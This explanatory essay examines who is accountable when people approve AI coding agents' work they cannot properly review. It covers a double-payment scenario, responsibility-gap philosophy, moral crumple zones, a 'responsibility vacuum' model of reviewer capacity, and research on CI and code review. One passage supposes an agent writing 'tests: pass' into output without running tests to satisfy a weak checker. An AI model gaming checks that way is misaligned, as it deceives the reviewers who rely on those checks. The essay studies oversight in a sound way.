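# Responsibility without control: accountability for AI agent outputs that human supervisors cannot review

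## What approval is meant to do, and when a reviewer cannot do it

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, acting on files, code or other systems. Many organisations that use agents require a person to approve the output before it takes effect, and hold that person accountable for the result. The practice is most visible in software development, where agents write code changes and developers approve them. It assumes that the person can tell a sound output from a faulty one. When the person lacks the time, knowledge or access to do so, the approval is still recorded, but it is no longer clear what it establishes.

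Approval of this kind is older than AI. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) traces it from the formal, in-person code inspections of the 1970s, through the pair programming of the 1990s and 2000s, to today's code review, in which a colleague reads a change on screen and comments on it when they choose. In each case, a developer reviewed code that another developer had written and presumably understood. Now an agent often writes the code instead.

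### One change, from task to failure

*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), a study of the documentation and contract terms of AI coding tools, begins with a scenario. A coding agent writes code for a task, a developer approves it, and the change later fails in production, the live system that customers use.

Suppose payments at an online shop sometimes fail because the outside company that processes them is slow to answer. A developer (the requester) assigns the problem to an agent. The agent creates a branch in the shop's repository, the shared store of its code and the code's history. A branch is a parallel version of the code that can be changed without affecting the main one. On the branch, the agent writes code that resends a payment request whenever no answer arrives within ten seconds.

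The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes submitted for review. On GitHub, a site for hosting code, the pull request page shows the description, the discussion, the results of automated checks and the diff, which displays what the change adds and removes. Reviewers use the diff to understand the change, as GitHub's *Pull requests* explains. Automated tests run the code on prepared cases and compare the outcome with the expected one. In the shop's tests, a stand-in for the payment company either answers in time or never receives the request, and every test passes.

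A second developer, the reviewer, reads the diff, sees that the tests pass and approves the change. An approval is the recorded act by which an authorised party lets an output take effect. Authority here is the formal right to approve or reject an output. Administrators commonly protect the main branch so that nobody can merge a change into it without the required approvals. The authorised party need not be human. In September 2026 GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a setting, off by default, that administrators can use to let Copilot, the company's AI coding assistant, submit an approval that counts toward the required number.

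After approval, someone merges the change, which makes the branch's edits part of the main version. Deployment then puts the merged code on the machines that serve customers. Three weeks later, the payment company's system runs slowly for an afternoon. It charges customers but responds late, so the new code sends the requests again and several hundred customers pay twice. Every line in the diff did what it appeared to do, but the fault came from how those lines interacted with an outside system that neither the diff nor the tests showed.

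### Accountability, blame and liability

People will now ask who was responsible, and the word covers several relations that can come apart.

Accountability, as defined in political science, is an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens calls that someone a "forum", which may be a manager, a court, a parliament or a professional body. The actor must tell the forum what they did, and the forum can ask questions and then pass judgement. Consequences must be possible, though they need not follow. At the shop, the forum might be a meeting of managers who ask the reviewer why she approved the change. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control, which includes giving orders and setting rules beforehand. Because accountability looks back at conduct, a person can owe an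 account of something she had little power to direct.

To be morally responsible for something is to be a fitting target of blame or praise for it. Causing an outcome is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out the two conditions philosophers usually name. The person must have had enough control over the action, and must have known enough about it and its consequences. Ignorance can excuse, but most philosophers deny that it does when the person is at fault for being ignorant. So not having read a change can excuse a reviewer, but it can also be what the reviewer is to blame for.

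Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or bear a penalty for it. People can be liable for harm they cause carelessly. Tort law, which deals with wrongs between private parties, also imposes strict liability for some very hazardous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* contrasts the duty in these activities, which is simply not to injure, with a driver's duty not to injure negligently. A person can also be liable for someone else's wrong. Under the common-law rule that Geistfeld (2024) describes, an employer is liable for the torts an employee commits within the scope of employment.

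The double payments show that these relations can occur separately. Suppose the reviewer read every line carefully, and only the payment company's logs, which she could not open, would have revealed the danger. Her managers can still call her in, question her and put a warning on her file. She is accountable, though it is hard to say what she did wrong. If she is blamed anyway, she is in what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. Suppose instead that she approved the change without opening it, and the double payments never happen. Nobody questions her and nobody is owed money, but she is still open to criticism. If the double payments do happen, the shop's owner may have to refund several hundred customers, even though he has never seen a pull request.

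A forum must also choose whom to hold to account, because the requester, the reviewer, the developer who wrote the stand-in for the tests, the administrator who set the approval rules and the company that sells the agent all contributed. Bovens, writing about public bodies, calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways a forum can respond: hold the organisation to account as a single actor, start with the person at the top, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each individual by what that individual contributed. He considers the last approach the most adequate morally because it is based on people's actual contributions rather than their formal positions. A rule that the approver answers for the change resembles this approach in naming an individual, but it selects her by her position in the process. How much she contributed depends on how much she was able to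 check.

### Why organisations ask for approval

The most familiar reason for reviewing code is to catch defects. GitHub lists catching issues early among the benefits of pull requests, alongside maintaining code quality. Older research suggests that only a modest share of review comments concern defects. Farrag and Saber cite a study by Bacchelli and Bird, who sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft and found that 14 per cent concerned defects and 29 per cent concerned improvements to the code. A second study, by Czerwonka and colleagues, put possible defects at about 15 per cent of comments and maintainability at half or more. These figures don't measure how much each comment matters, and one that prevents a double charge may matter more than fifty about variable names. In three open-source projects, McIntosh and colleagues found more defects after release in components whose changes had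 received little participation in review. This correlation is consistent with attentive review doing some good, though the neglected components may have had other problems.

Organisations also want to separate duties, so that nobody can both make a change and put it into effect alone. This guards against fraud as well as error. Agents complicate the rule because the requester started the work but did not write the code. GitHub treats the requester much as it would an author. Where a repository requires approvals, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* specifies that the requester's approval of Copilot's pull request does not count and that another reviewer must approve it. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* gives the purpose as an independent review before the merge. But the independent reviewer usually knows less about the task than the requester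 does, and may be the first person to read the code.

Review also spreads knowledge. Dorner and colleagues describe it as a communication network as well as a quality check, a way for a team to maintain a common understanding of its code and share responsibility for it. When an agent writes the code, part of that exchange is lost. The reviewer may still learn from reading the change, but a comment addressed to the agent corrects the change without teaching a colleague anything.

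Finally, approval leaves an audit trail. After the double charges, an investigator can find out which account approved the change. But as Farrag and Saber point out, an approval records that a party with authority performed an action, not what that party understood. Some of the surrounding evidence also expires. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, GitHub keeps data from automated checks for 400 days, then archives it and permanently deletes it ten days later. After two years, an investigator may find the approval but not the test results the reviewer relied on.

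Only some of these purposes depend on the reviewer's understanding. A reviewer who cannot judge the payment change can still supply a second name and a dated record, which satisfy the separation of duties on paper and fill in the audit trail. However, she is unlikely to catch the defect, and she will not learn how the shop's payments work. An organisation can keep the formal benefits of approval while losing the others, and a record that lists only approvals will not show the loss.

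### Four ways of being unable to check

A reviewer may have too little time to understand a change. GitHub advises reviewers to take a change one file at a time, and its *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* describes a progress bar that shows how many files the reviewer has viewed. A reviewer can view fourteen files in a minute or two but may need an afternoon to understand them. Dorner and colleagues surveyed 100 developers at five companies, who reported a median of about three hours of review a week. A developer with three hours can give six changes half an hour each, but if agents raise the number to twenty, each gets nine minutes. In the survey, 47 per cent expected to spend more time on review in five years and 23 per cent expected to spend less. Several expected AI to produce a great deal more code to read. These are volunteers' estimates and expectations, which are weak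 evidence of what reviewers will do.

**Too little expertise.** More time would not help a reviewer who has never worked with payments. To see the fault, she has to know that a charge may have gone through even if the payment company never responded, and that a repeated request needs a label so that the company can recognise it as a repeat. Without that knowledge, she may find nothing wrong and approve in good faith. This makes lack of expertise harder to notice than lack of time, which a reviewer can feel.

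Even an expert with a free week could still miss the fault if she couldn't open the evidence that would reveal it, such as the payment company's logs or the steps the agent took to reach its solution. The evidence she does see can also mislead her. GitHub notes that a skipped job reports its status as "Success" and does not block a merge, even if the job is a required check. A reviewer who relies on that status may think a test passed when it never ran.

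**No real power to refuse.** The reviewer may understand the change and have formal authority to refuse it, but her refusal does not stop it, or the consequences for her are too serious. Software settings can create this situation. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes a deployment step for which an organisation can name up to six people or teams as required reviewers. Only one of them has to approve, so the change can go ahead on a colleague's approval despite her doubts. Administrators can also bypass the protection rules by default, although an organisation can switch that off. Workplace pressure has the same effect, for instance when a manager has promised the release for Friday and regards each refusal as a delay.

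The differences matter for blame. Lack of time, expertise or evidence affects what the reviewer knows, whereas lack of power affects what she controls. A reviewer who knows she has not been able to check the payment change still knows something relevant to whether she should approve it. If she is free to decline, she can write that she is unable to judge the change and withhold approval, so her excuse for approving it anyway is weaker than it first seems. If she cannot realistically decline, the excuse is much stronger, and attention shifts to whoever arranged the work that way. Reviewers who do not realise what they are missing do not fit neatly into either case.

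### Reports, decisions and messages

The same problem arises outside software. A consultant may sign a sixty-page report in which an agent has cited two hundred documents that she has not opened. A caseworker may approve an agent's recommendation to refuse a benefit claim after reading the agent's own summary of the file, with no way of telling what the summary left out. A manager may approve messages to customers in batches of fifty. In some respects these approvers are worse off than the shop's reviewer. They often have no diff showing what changed and no automated tests to run. A developer can reverse a merged change, but nobody can reliably recall a message that a customer has read. The problem is easiest to study in code because software teams keep unusually detailed records of who proposed, approved and merged each change.

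## Philosophical arguments about responsibility without control

The two usual conditions for moral responsibility are control and knowledge. The shop's reviewer seems at first to meet the control condition, because she was free to withhold her approval, even though she had no say in how the agent wrote the payment change or in the payment company's slowdown that afternoon. She lacked knowledge, since nothing on the pull request page showed the danger.

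Considering the conditions separately, though, makes her control look greater than it was. She could object to any change, but she could not tell which one was faulty. If one change in fifty has a fault like this and all fifty look alike to her, she can be sure of blocking it only by blocking all fifty. Drawing on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a person has the relevant kind of control only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives based on those facts. On that view, the reviewer had full control over her own approval but very little control over the double payments.

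### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias starts with ordinary machines, whose manuals describe what they will do and so pass control from the maker to the operator. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. A machine that learns while in use upsets this division of responsibility, because no manual can list what it will do.

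1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it.
2. The maker of a machine that learns in use cannot predict or determine its later behaviour.
3. The operator often cannot supervise it either, because the machine has information the operator lacks, or works too fast, or would need an expert whom nobody can afford.
4. So there is a growing class of harms over which nobody has enough control to be justly responsible.
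5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
6. So society must find a new way of dealing with such harms, or else blame people unjustly.

Matthias gives the example of a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system had since changed its own settings to suit the building. Matthias concedes that the manufacturer may still be at fault for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but that is different from being responsible for this particular wait.

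The second premise fits a coding agent only in part. The lift keeps changing, but the payment change is fixed text by the time the reviewer sees it. Matthias treats code that anyone can read line by line as the easy case, in which a programmer can find each error and rightly answer for it. Genetic programming, which his paper also discusses, is closer to a coding agent. Simulated evolution writes the program, and machine-written code comes between the programmer and the product. The process is obscure, but the product can be inspected. Any responsibility gap at the shop must therefore come mostly from the third premise, about supervision.

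In a footnote, Matthias considers human checking of a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. A human expert could verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it, but he replies that if every machine could have such an expert, nobody would need the machine. That is persuasive for a remote clinic, but the shop employs people who understand payments and uses an agent so that the same staff can produce more changes. Matthias counts supervision as impossible whether it is impossible in principle or just too expensive, and the difference matters a great deal for blame. Nobody is at fault for missing a check that no human could have done, but if the shop could have paid for a check and preferred not to, somebody made that decision with some idea of the risk. The fourth step, that nobody had enough control, then does not follow.

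The argument also does not apply to all of the law. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but strict liability never depended on the kind of control his first premise requires.

### What would count as meaningful control

If control is what matters, it would help to know how much a person needs. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it refers to the principle that humans should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) define the phrase in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They consider presence in the process insufficient, because a person whose task is to press a button whenever a light comes on is present but controls almost nothing.

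"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" begins with Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which holds a person responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. The paper extends that process to include the machines through which people act, and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts of the situation. The test is how the system would have behaved had those reasons or facts been different, an idea taken from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but researchers found that it relied on the snow behind the wolves rather than on the animals themselves. It would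 have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

The same test applies to an approval: would the reviewer have withheld it if the payment change had been unsafe, and given it if the change had been safe? Someone who approves everything passes only the second half. Someone who approves whenever the software tests pass is in the classifier's position, because her approvals follow the test results. At the shop, the software tests passed a version that did not label repeated requests properly, and they would also have passed one that did. The reviewer would have approved either version, so her approval was no evidence about whether the change had that fault. The standard is a level of reliability that is reasonable for the purpose, not perfection. A reviewer who misses one fault in five may be reliable enough for changes to a page's fonts but far too unreliable for changes to payments.

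A change that works perfectly can also fail to reflect human reasons. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, point out that an agent adding a feature may also settle how long the feature keeps user data, or whether a new screen works for people who use screen readers. A developer may then approve the result without anyone having deliberately made these choices. Their review of 33 philosophy papers on AI agents led them to ask whether approving a large agent-written pull request is meaningful control in the 2018 sense, which they leave as an open question for research.

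Under the tracing condition, at least one person who helps to design or use the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. The condition fails if no single person meets both requirements. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will handle them, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could easily happen with software. The vendor's engineers might know that the agent performs poorly in tests with outside services but assume that customers will catch the errors, while the reviewer knows that she will have to answer for the change but overestimates the agent.

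A generous reading of "in a position to understand" might include a reviewer who has a link to the documentation and no time to open it. But the authors doubt that military commanders would satisfy the condition merely because procedures told them to assess a weapon's range, software and legal limits before using it. They ask whether people can make such assessments in practice, and a reviewer with nine minutes per change usually cannot.

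But the shop as a whole may still have control even if the reviewer's approval was uninformed. A system may track the reasons of its designers or of legislators, and the person who understands it may work in another department. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also allow for changes to the system's surroundings, such as separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. If a payments engineer had confined the agent to code that can't charge anyone, that precaution might have given the shop meaningful control even with a careless reviewer, whose approval would have added little.

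### When blame falls on the nearest person

Matthias worries that there will be nobody whom people can justly blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discusses how people may blame someone anyway. The title compares that person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame, and this protects the technology's reputation.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, so water drained away from the core. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading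 of the water level around the core, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error.

Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that the story left out others who contributed to it. The plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the clogged equipment and saved money on valve tests, designers had built a control room that concealed the state of the reactor, and regulators had given valve maintenance little attention.

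The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, which is called a stall. When the angle became extreme, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. The official investigation described a combination of causes, but American news coverage focused on the pilots.

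Certification had much to do with this. Under the rules Elish describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The rules don't recognize a failure in the handover itself, so the pilot is the only component that can have malfunctioned. A workplace can produce the same result without formal certification. If the agent's task counts as complete once it opens a pull request, every later fault is treated as something the reviewer should have caught.

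Operators are not always blamed for accidents. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests two reasons. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no sign that anything was wrong, apart from patients who reported pain. The second reason also applies to the reviewer, who saw no warning. The first may not, because her name is on the approval from the start, while it may take weeks to reconstruct what the payment company's system did.

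Elish's closest example to a code approval is Tesla's 2015 proposal that drivers click the turn signal to approve a lane change before a self-driving car made it. The click takes a fraction of a second and turns a lane change chosen by the software into the driver's decision. Elish also discusses the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash. She chose all these accidents to illustrate her idea, so they cannot show how often blame falls on the wrong person. She is also writing mainly about American public opinion rather than legal liability.

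A moral crumple zone is easy to confuse with a responsibility gap because both separate responsibility from control. In a gap, no one meets the conditions for responsibility, so there is no right person to blame, whereas in a crumple zone people blame the wrong person, or someone who deserves only a small part of the blame. (Romanchuk and Bondar's "responsibility vacuum" concerns the decision itself, which nobody has both the authority to make and the capacity to understand.) One way to tell a gap from a crumple zone is to ask whether anyone other than the reviewer had control over what went wrong. At the shop several people did, including whoever let an agent work on payments and whoever decided how many changes a reviewer should get through in a day. Blaming the reviewer alone would therefore be a case of Elish's crumple zone, and it is doubtful that it would also be a case of Matthias's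 responsibility gap.

### Responsibility for the earlier choice

A defender of approval rules can reply that a reviewer who could not understand a change when she approved it may still be to blame for having got into that position. Philosophers use the example of a drunk driver who cannot control his car when it crashes, but who chose to drink knowing he would drive. He is responsible for the crash because of that earlier choice. This idea, called tracing, inspired the second condition for meaningful human control.

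The reviewer made two earlier choices that might make her responsible. The first was to accept the job. The drunk driver's guilt depends on his having foreseen the danger, and if she joined the shop when colleagues wrote all the code, she could hardly have foreseen approving twenty agent-written changes a week. Someone who takes the role today, after seeing the queue, is easier to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the comparable case of a pilot, who ought to check before a flight whether the aircraft's automatic systems will let him do his duty. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible for a collision he was later powerless to prevent. But a pilot has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if he did what he could and the fault was theirs, they are responsible instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers have a duty not to make such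 checks impossible or unduly difficult.

The second choice, to sign work she has not read, is much closer to the harm. A reviewer who approves a payment change without opening it knows what she has skipped, so she is easier to fault than one who reads every line but lacks the expertise to judge it. A reviewer who vaguely senses that the change is beyond her, but approves it because the tests passed, falls between the two. She is probably somewhat to blame, and more so if asking a colleague would have taken ten minutes.

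It is less clear what the careless reviewer is to blame for. The fault was not visible in the diff or the tests, so she might well have approved the change even if she had read it as carefully as she could. If so, her carelessness made no difference to the customers who paid twice. Her managers can still fairly criticise her for taking a risk with customers' money that she had no right to take, but it would be a stretch to call her responsible for the double payments themselves. Tracing blame for a crash back to the driver's drinking is convincing because drinking makes a crash more likely. To trace blame to a careless approval in the same way, someone would need to show that a proper review had a fair chance of finding the fault.

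### Doubts about the gap

Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* divides writers on responsibility gaps into three groups: those who doubt that the gaps exist, those who think they exist but need not cause much concern, and those who are concerned. The doubters disagree with one another about why Matthias is wrong.

Himmelreich (2019) argues against the premise about control, which in the military version of the argument is that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts unwarranted harm. He also takes some steps towards a more general claim, that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. This does not support holding the reviewer responsible, because she does not command the agent and did not decide that the shop would use one. A commander's position is closer to that of the requester, who gave the agent its task, and closest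 to that of the manager who chose to put agents to work on payments.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that there are no responsibility gaps. Some harms are nobody's fault, and for the rest, blame is appropriate but indirect, and belongs to designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. They think people should worry instead about whether a machine's risks are morally acceptable. Kiener (2025) comes to nearly the opposite view from Matthias, finding an abundance of responsibility in which many people are responsible for the same harm. The double payments fit this description well, which leaves the problem of dividing the blame. A rule that names the approver as responsible settles this quickly, but not necessarily correctly.

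In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) disputes the assumption that technology creates a responsibility gap. He opposes both the pessimists who would halt the technology and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, connect the dispute to older disagreements about responsibility, especially about the importance of reactions such as resentment and gratitude. The choice of theory affects whether the reviewer counts as responsible. If being responsible means being someone who should explain her intentions and beliefs, she qualifies, since she can say what she read and why she approved the output. If it means being someone whom the customers may rightly resent, her explanation might excuse her.

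Peter Königs takes a more optimistic view in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* and poses two challenges to the pessimists. According to Champagne's *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Königs grants that autonomous robots create gaps but denies that these need be a problem. Champagne finds this as incoherent as a calamity that bothers nobody. His objection depends heavily on the word "gap", and Königs could probably avoid it by speaking of harms for which nobody is to blame. That would still leave the question of what the victims lose. Customers who paid twice can get their money back even if nobody is to blame, but some will also want someone to admit having done wrong. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further than Königs and argues that some gaps are welcome.

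Even if these writers are right, the person who approved a change is not necessarily to blame for it. Some of them always find responsibility but divide it among many people, while others accept that there may be no one to blame.

### Taking responsibility on, and having no choice

A person can take on duties by agreeing to be responsible, but her agreement doesn't make her guilty of what goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She cannot blame the coin, because she chose the method knowing it was random. A reviewer might likewise declare that she will answer for whatever the agent produces. Her promise can oblige her to explain a failure and help put it right, just as a man who promises to pay for any window his neighbour's children break owes the money when they break one. But he has not broken the window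 or been careless with a ball. If the reviewer is guilty of anything, it is of promising more than she could check, and the coin-tosser is in a similar position.

This changes if the reviewer could not refuse. Suppose her manager will dismiss her unless she reviews the agent's work, and she cannot afford to lose the job. Fischer and Ravizza list coercive threats among the factors that excuse people from responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a well-known case in which a captain tells a man named Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, or all of them will be. The philosopher Frances Kamm concludes that responsibility traces back to the captain, who set up the choice. Having to do unwelcome reviews is far less extreme, but a credible threat of dismissal may still excuse a good deal, while a manager's irritation excuses little.

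The arguments from accepting the role and from voluntary promise then fail, because the reviewer did not accept the role in any sense that could make her blameworthy. Himmelreich's reply is stronger here, since the person in command now controls the reviewer's working conditions as well as the use of the agent. Designers and manufacturers can still be indirectly to blame, because their blame never depended on her consent. The abundance of responsibility that Kiener describes also remains, though the reviewer's share of it is smaller. It is still possible to hold that a harm may have no culprit, but that does not excuse her manager if he knew that she could not do the checking.

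The rest of the argument from signing unread work depends on what the supervisor could have done short of refusing to sign. If she could have written "I have not been able to check the payment logic" next to her approval at no serious risk to herself, but instead let her colleagues believe she had checked it, she is to blame for misleading them. If her manager had also told her to leave such comments out, he is mainly to blame for that too.

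## Models of review capacity and of where liability reduces harm

A reviewer who can properly check ten changes a day cannot properly check a hundred, however conscientious she is. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) uses this observation to model what happens to approval as agents produce more work, focusing on when a reviewer can no longer understand that work. The economics of accident law covers the separate question of whose liability for a harm would make it less likely.

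### Authority, capacity and the threshold

Romanchuk and Bondar start by distinguishing authority, the formal right to decide, from capacity. A person or body can have authority without understanding the decision. It has capacity if, in the time available, it can work out what the decision involves and how it could go wrong, well enough to justify holding it responsible. Expertise alone is not enough for this, because capacity also depends on time, attention and access to evidence such as the code and records of what it did when it ran.

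A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision takes effect and nobody has both properties. For a decision D and any entity E:

Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ¬∃E [Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D)]

The definition covers everyone, not just the reviewer, so there is no vacuum if the shop's senior payments engineer has the right to approve changes and the time to study this one. The requester may understand the task better than anyone, but GitHub does not count her approval of the agent's pull request. A rule meant to secure an independent check can therefore also separate authority from understanding.

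The model then compares G, the number of decisions that need approval in a given period, with H, the number a reviewer can meaningfully verify in that period. While G is no greater than H, she can study every decision. As G rises above H, she has less time for each, and once G exceeds τH she has too little time to understand them. The threshold τ (tau) varies with the difficulty of the decisions, the reviewer's expertise and her tools. Romanchuk and Bondar describe crossing it as a phase transition, an abrupt change rather than a gradual decline. They expect it to lead to ritual review, in which the reviewer still approves or rejects decisions and leaves the same audit trail, but her action no longer depends on understanding them.

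They derive this result from five assumptions:

1. Agents can generate decisions faster than any fixed human capacity can verify them.
2. Approval requires a formal human act, such as a recorded sign-off.
3. Each decision needs its own approval, and nobody has the role of owning a whole batch.
4. Pressure within the organisation favours output over depth of checking.
5. The organisation assigns authority over individual decisions, rather than over batches or the system as a whole.

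The argument applies only to decisions that are irreversible or expensive to get wrong, among which Romanchuk and Bondar include merges, deployments and payments.

### A reviewer with 240 minutes

Suppose a reviewer has 240 minutes a day and a full check takes 20, so H is 12. Suppose also that she needs at least 15 minutes to understand a change. She can then understand at most 16 changes a day, so the threshold is 16 changes and τ is 16 divided by 12, or about 1.33. The table compares spreading her time evenly across the changes with giving each change 20 minutes and stopping when the day ends.

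| Changes a day (G) | Minutes each, spread evenly | Understood, spread evenly | Understood, at 20 minutes each | Left unread, at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 17 | about 14 | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| 48 | 5 | 0 | 12 | 36 |

If she spreads her time evenly, a seventeenth change leaves her less than 20 minutes for each, so she can no longer review any of them adequately. If she works through them at 20 minutes each, she still reviews sixteen and only the seventeenth goes unread. The abrupt collapse therefore depends on how she divides her time, which neither the five assumptions nor the definition of capacity specifies. The definition concerns one decision at a time, and on a day with 48 changes she could find 20 minutes for any one of them, though not for all.

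Working this way does not remove the vacuum. The other 36 changes still need approval, and if she signs them unread, nobody has both authorised and understood three-quarters of the day's decisions. If she leaves them unsigned, the backlog grows by 36 changes a day and reaches 180 after a five-day week, which would take her fifteen days to check in full. Pressure for output, Romanchuk and Bondar's fourth assumption, is a plausible reason for her to sign them unread.

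But choosing the right twelve to read could prevent a good deal of harm. If six of the 48 changes touch payments, she can check all six fully and still have two hours left. Some reviewers already ration their attention similarly. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of reviewers, one respondent had stopped reviewing broad generated changes in a single pass, and 9 per cent had begun using AI tools to sort or pre-check changes. However, it is hard to recognise a risky change before reading it. An edit to the code that handles all the shop's network requests could cause double payments even if it contains no reference to payments.

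Romanchuk and Bondar offer no measurements and argue that none are needed, because their argument requires only that some threshold exists. They are right that for any fixed H some value of G is too large, but this does not tell the shop whether it has passed its own threshold. An organisation that can hire reviewers can also raise H. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 pull requests a week, and cautions that this number does not measure how deeply anyone reviews them. At twelve full checks a day each, 22 reviewers could check 1,300 pull requests in a five-day week, though employing them would be expensive.

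Better tools could also raise H. A simulator that showed how each change behaves when the payment company is slow might halve the time for a full check, which would double H to 24. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that such improvements only move the threshold, because agents can always produce more. Agents can produce more, but someone at the shop decides how many to run.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models the human effort needed for verification as at least c × E, where E is the size of the task and c is a positive number that falls as trust in the agent grows. This model has no sudden collapse. If long experience justified inspecting only a quarter of an agent's changes, 48 changes would again fit into 240 minutes. But the experience needed to gain that trust grows with the size of the task, and a random quarter would include a single faulty change only one time in four. Sampling is better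 suited to finding recurring faults than isolated ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) recommends it for detecting systematic failures of understanding among the people who direct agents.

### Whether more automated tests make things worse

When a faulty change gets through, a common response is to add automated checks. Running such checks on every proposed change is called continuous integration (CI). The checks can show that the code builds and passes existing tests, but not that the tests are sufficient or that the code does what it was meant to do.

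Romanchuk and Bondar argue that extra automated checks make the vacuum arrive sooner. A green tick takes a second to read and a diff may take twenty minutes, so a reviewer short of time relies on the ticks and reads less code. Over time, reviewers stop opening the code routinely, though they still can, and they get worse at judging it. If this lengthened a full check from 20 minutes to 30, H would fall from 12 to 8 with the same staff and hours. Some of the ticks are also less reliable than they look. Romanchuk and Bondar's example program includes a checker that accepts any output containing the words "tests: pass", which an agent could write without running a test.

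Research on CI gives this argument partial support. Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik (2020), in *The silent helper*, studied 685 GitHub projects and found that developers discussed pull requests less after adopting CI, but did not reduce their revisions to the same degree. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) puts the drop at about one review comment per pull request. Reviewers may have been paying less attention, or they may no longer have needed to point out problems CI had already caught. Rahman and Roy (2018), in *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews*, found contrary evidence in 578,000 automated builds. Successful builds were more likely to attract new reviewers, and projects that built often were reviewed more steadily.

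Developers' accounts are just as divided. In *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023), one developer described their project's rule as "If CI is green and PR looks sane, merge", which is close to ritual review. Another said automatic style checks left more time to think about architecture and logic.

*Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant result for the double payments. It examined six large open-source projects before and after each adopted GitHub's built-in automation. Among pull requests that involved tests, both the probability that reviewers commented on test code and the density of their comments fell to a median of zero. Attention moved towards production code, which contradicts the idea that reviewers simply stop looking at code. The shift is still worrying, because reviewers who trust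 a passing test without reading it would miss the weakness in the shop's safeguards. That weakness was in a test, where the stand-in for the payment company never answered late.

All of these studies use comments or participation as a proxy for attention, but a reviewer can understand a change without writing anything. None of them measures reviewers past the point where G exceeds H, which is where Romanchuk and Bondar expect the effect.

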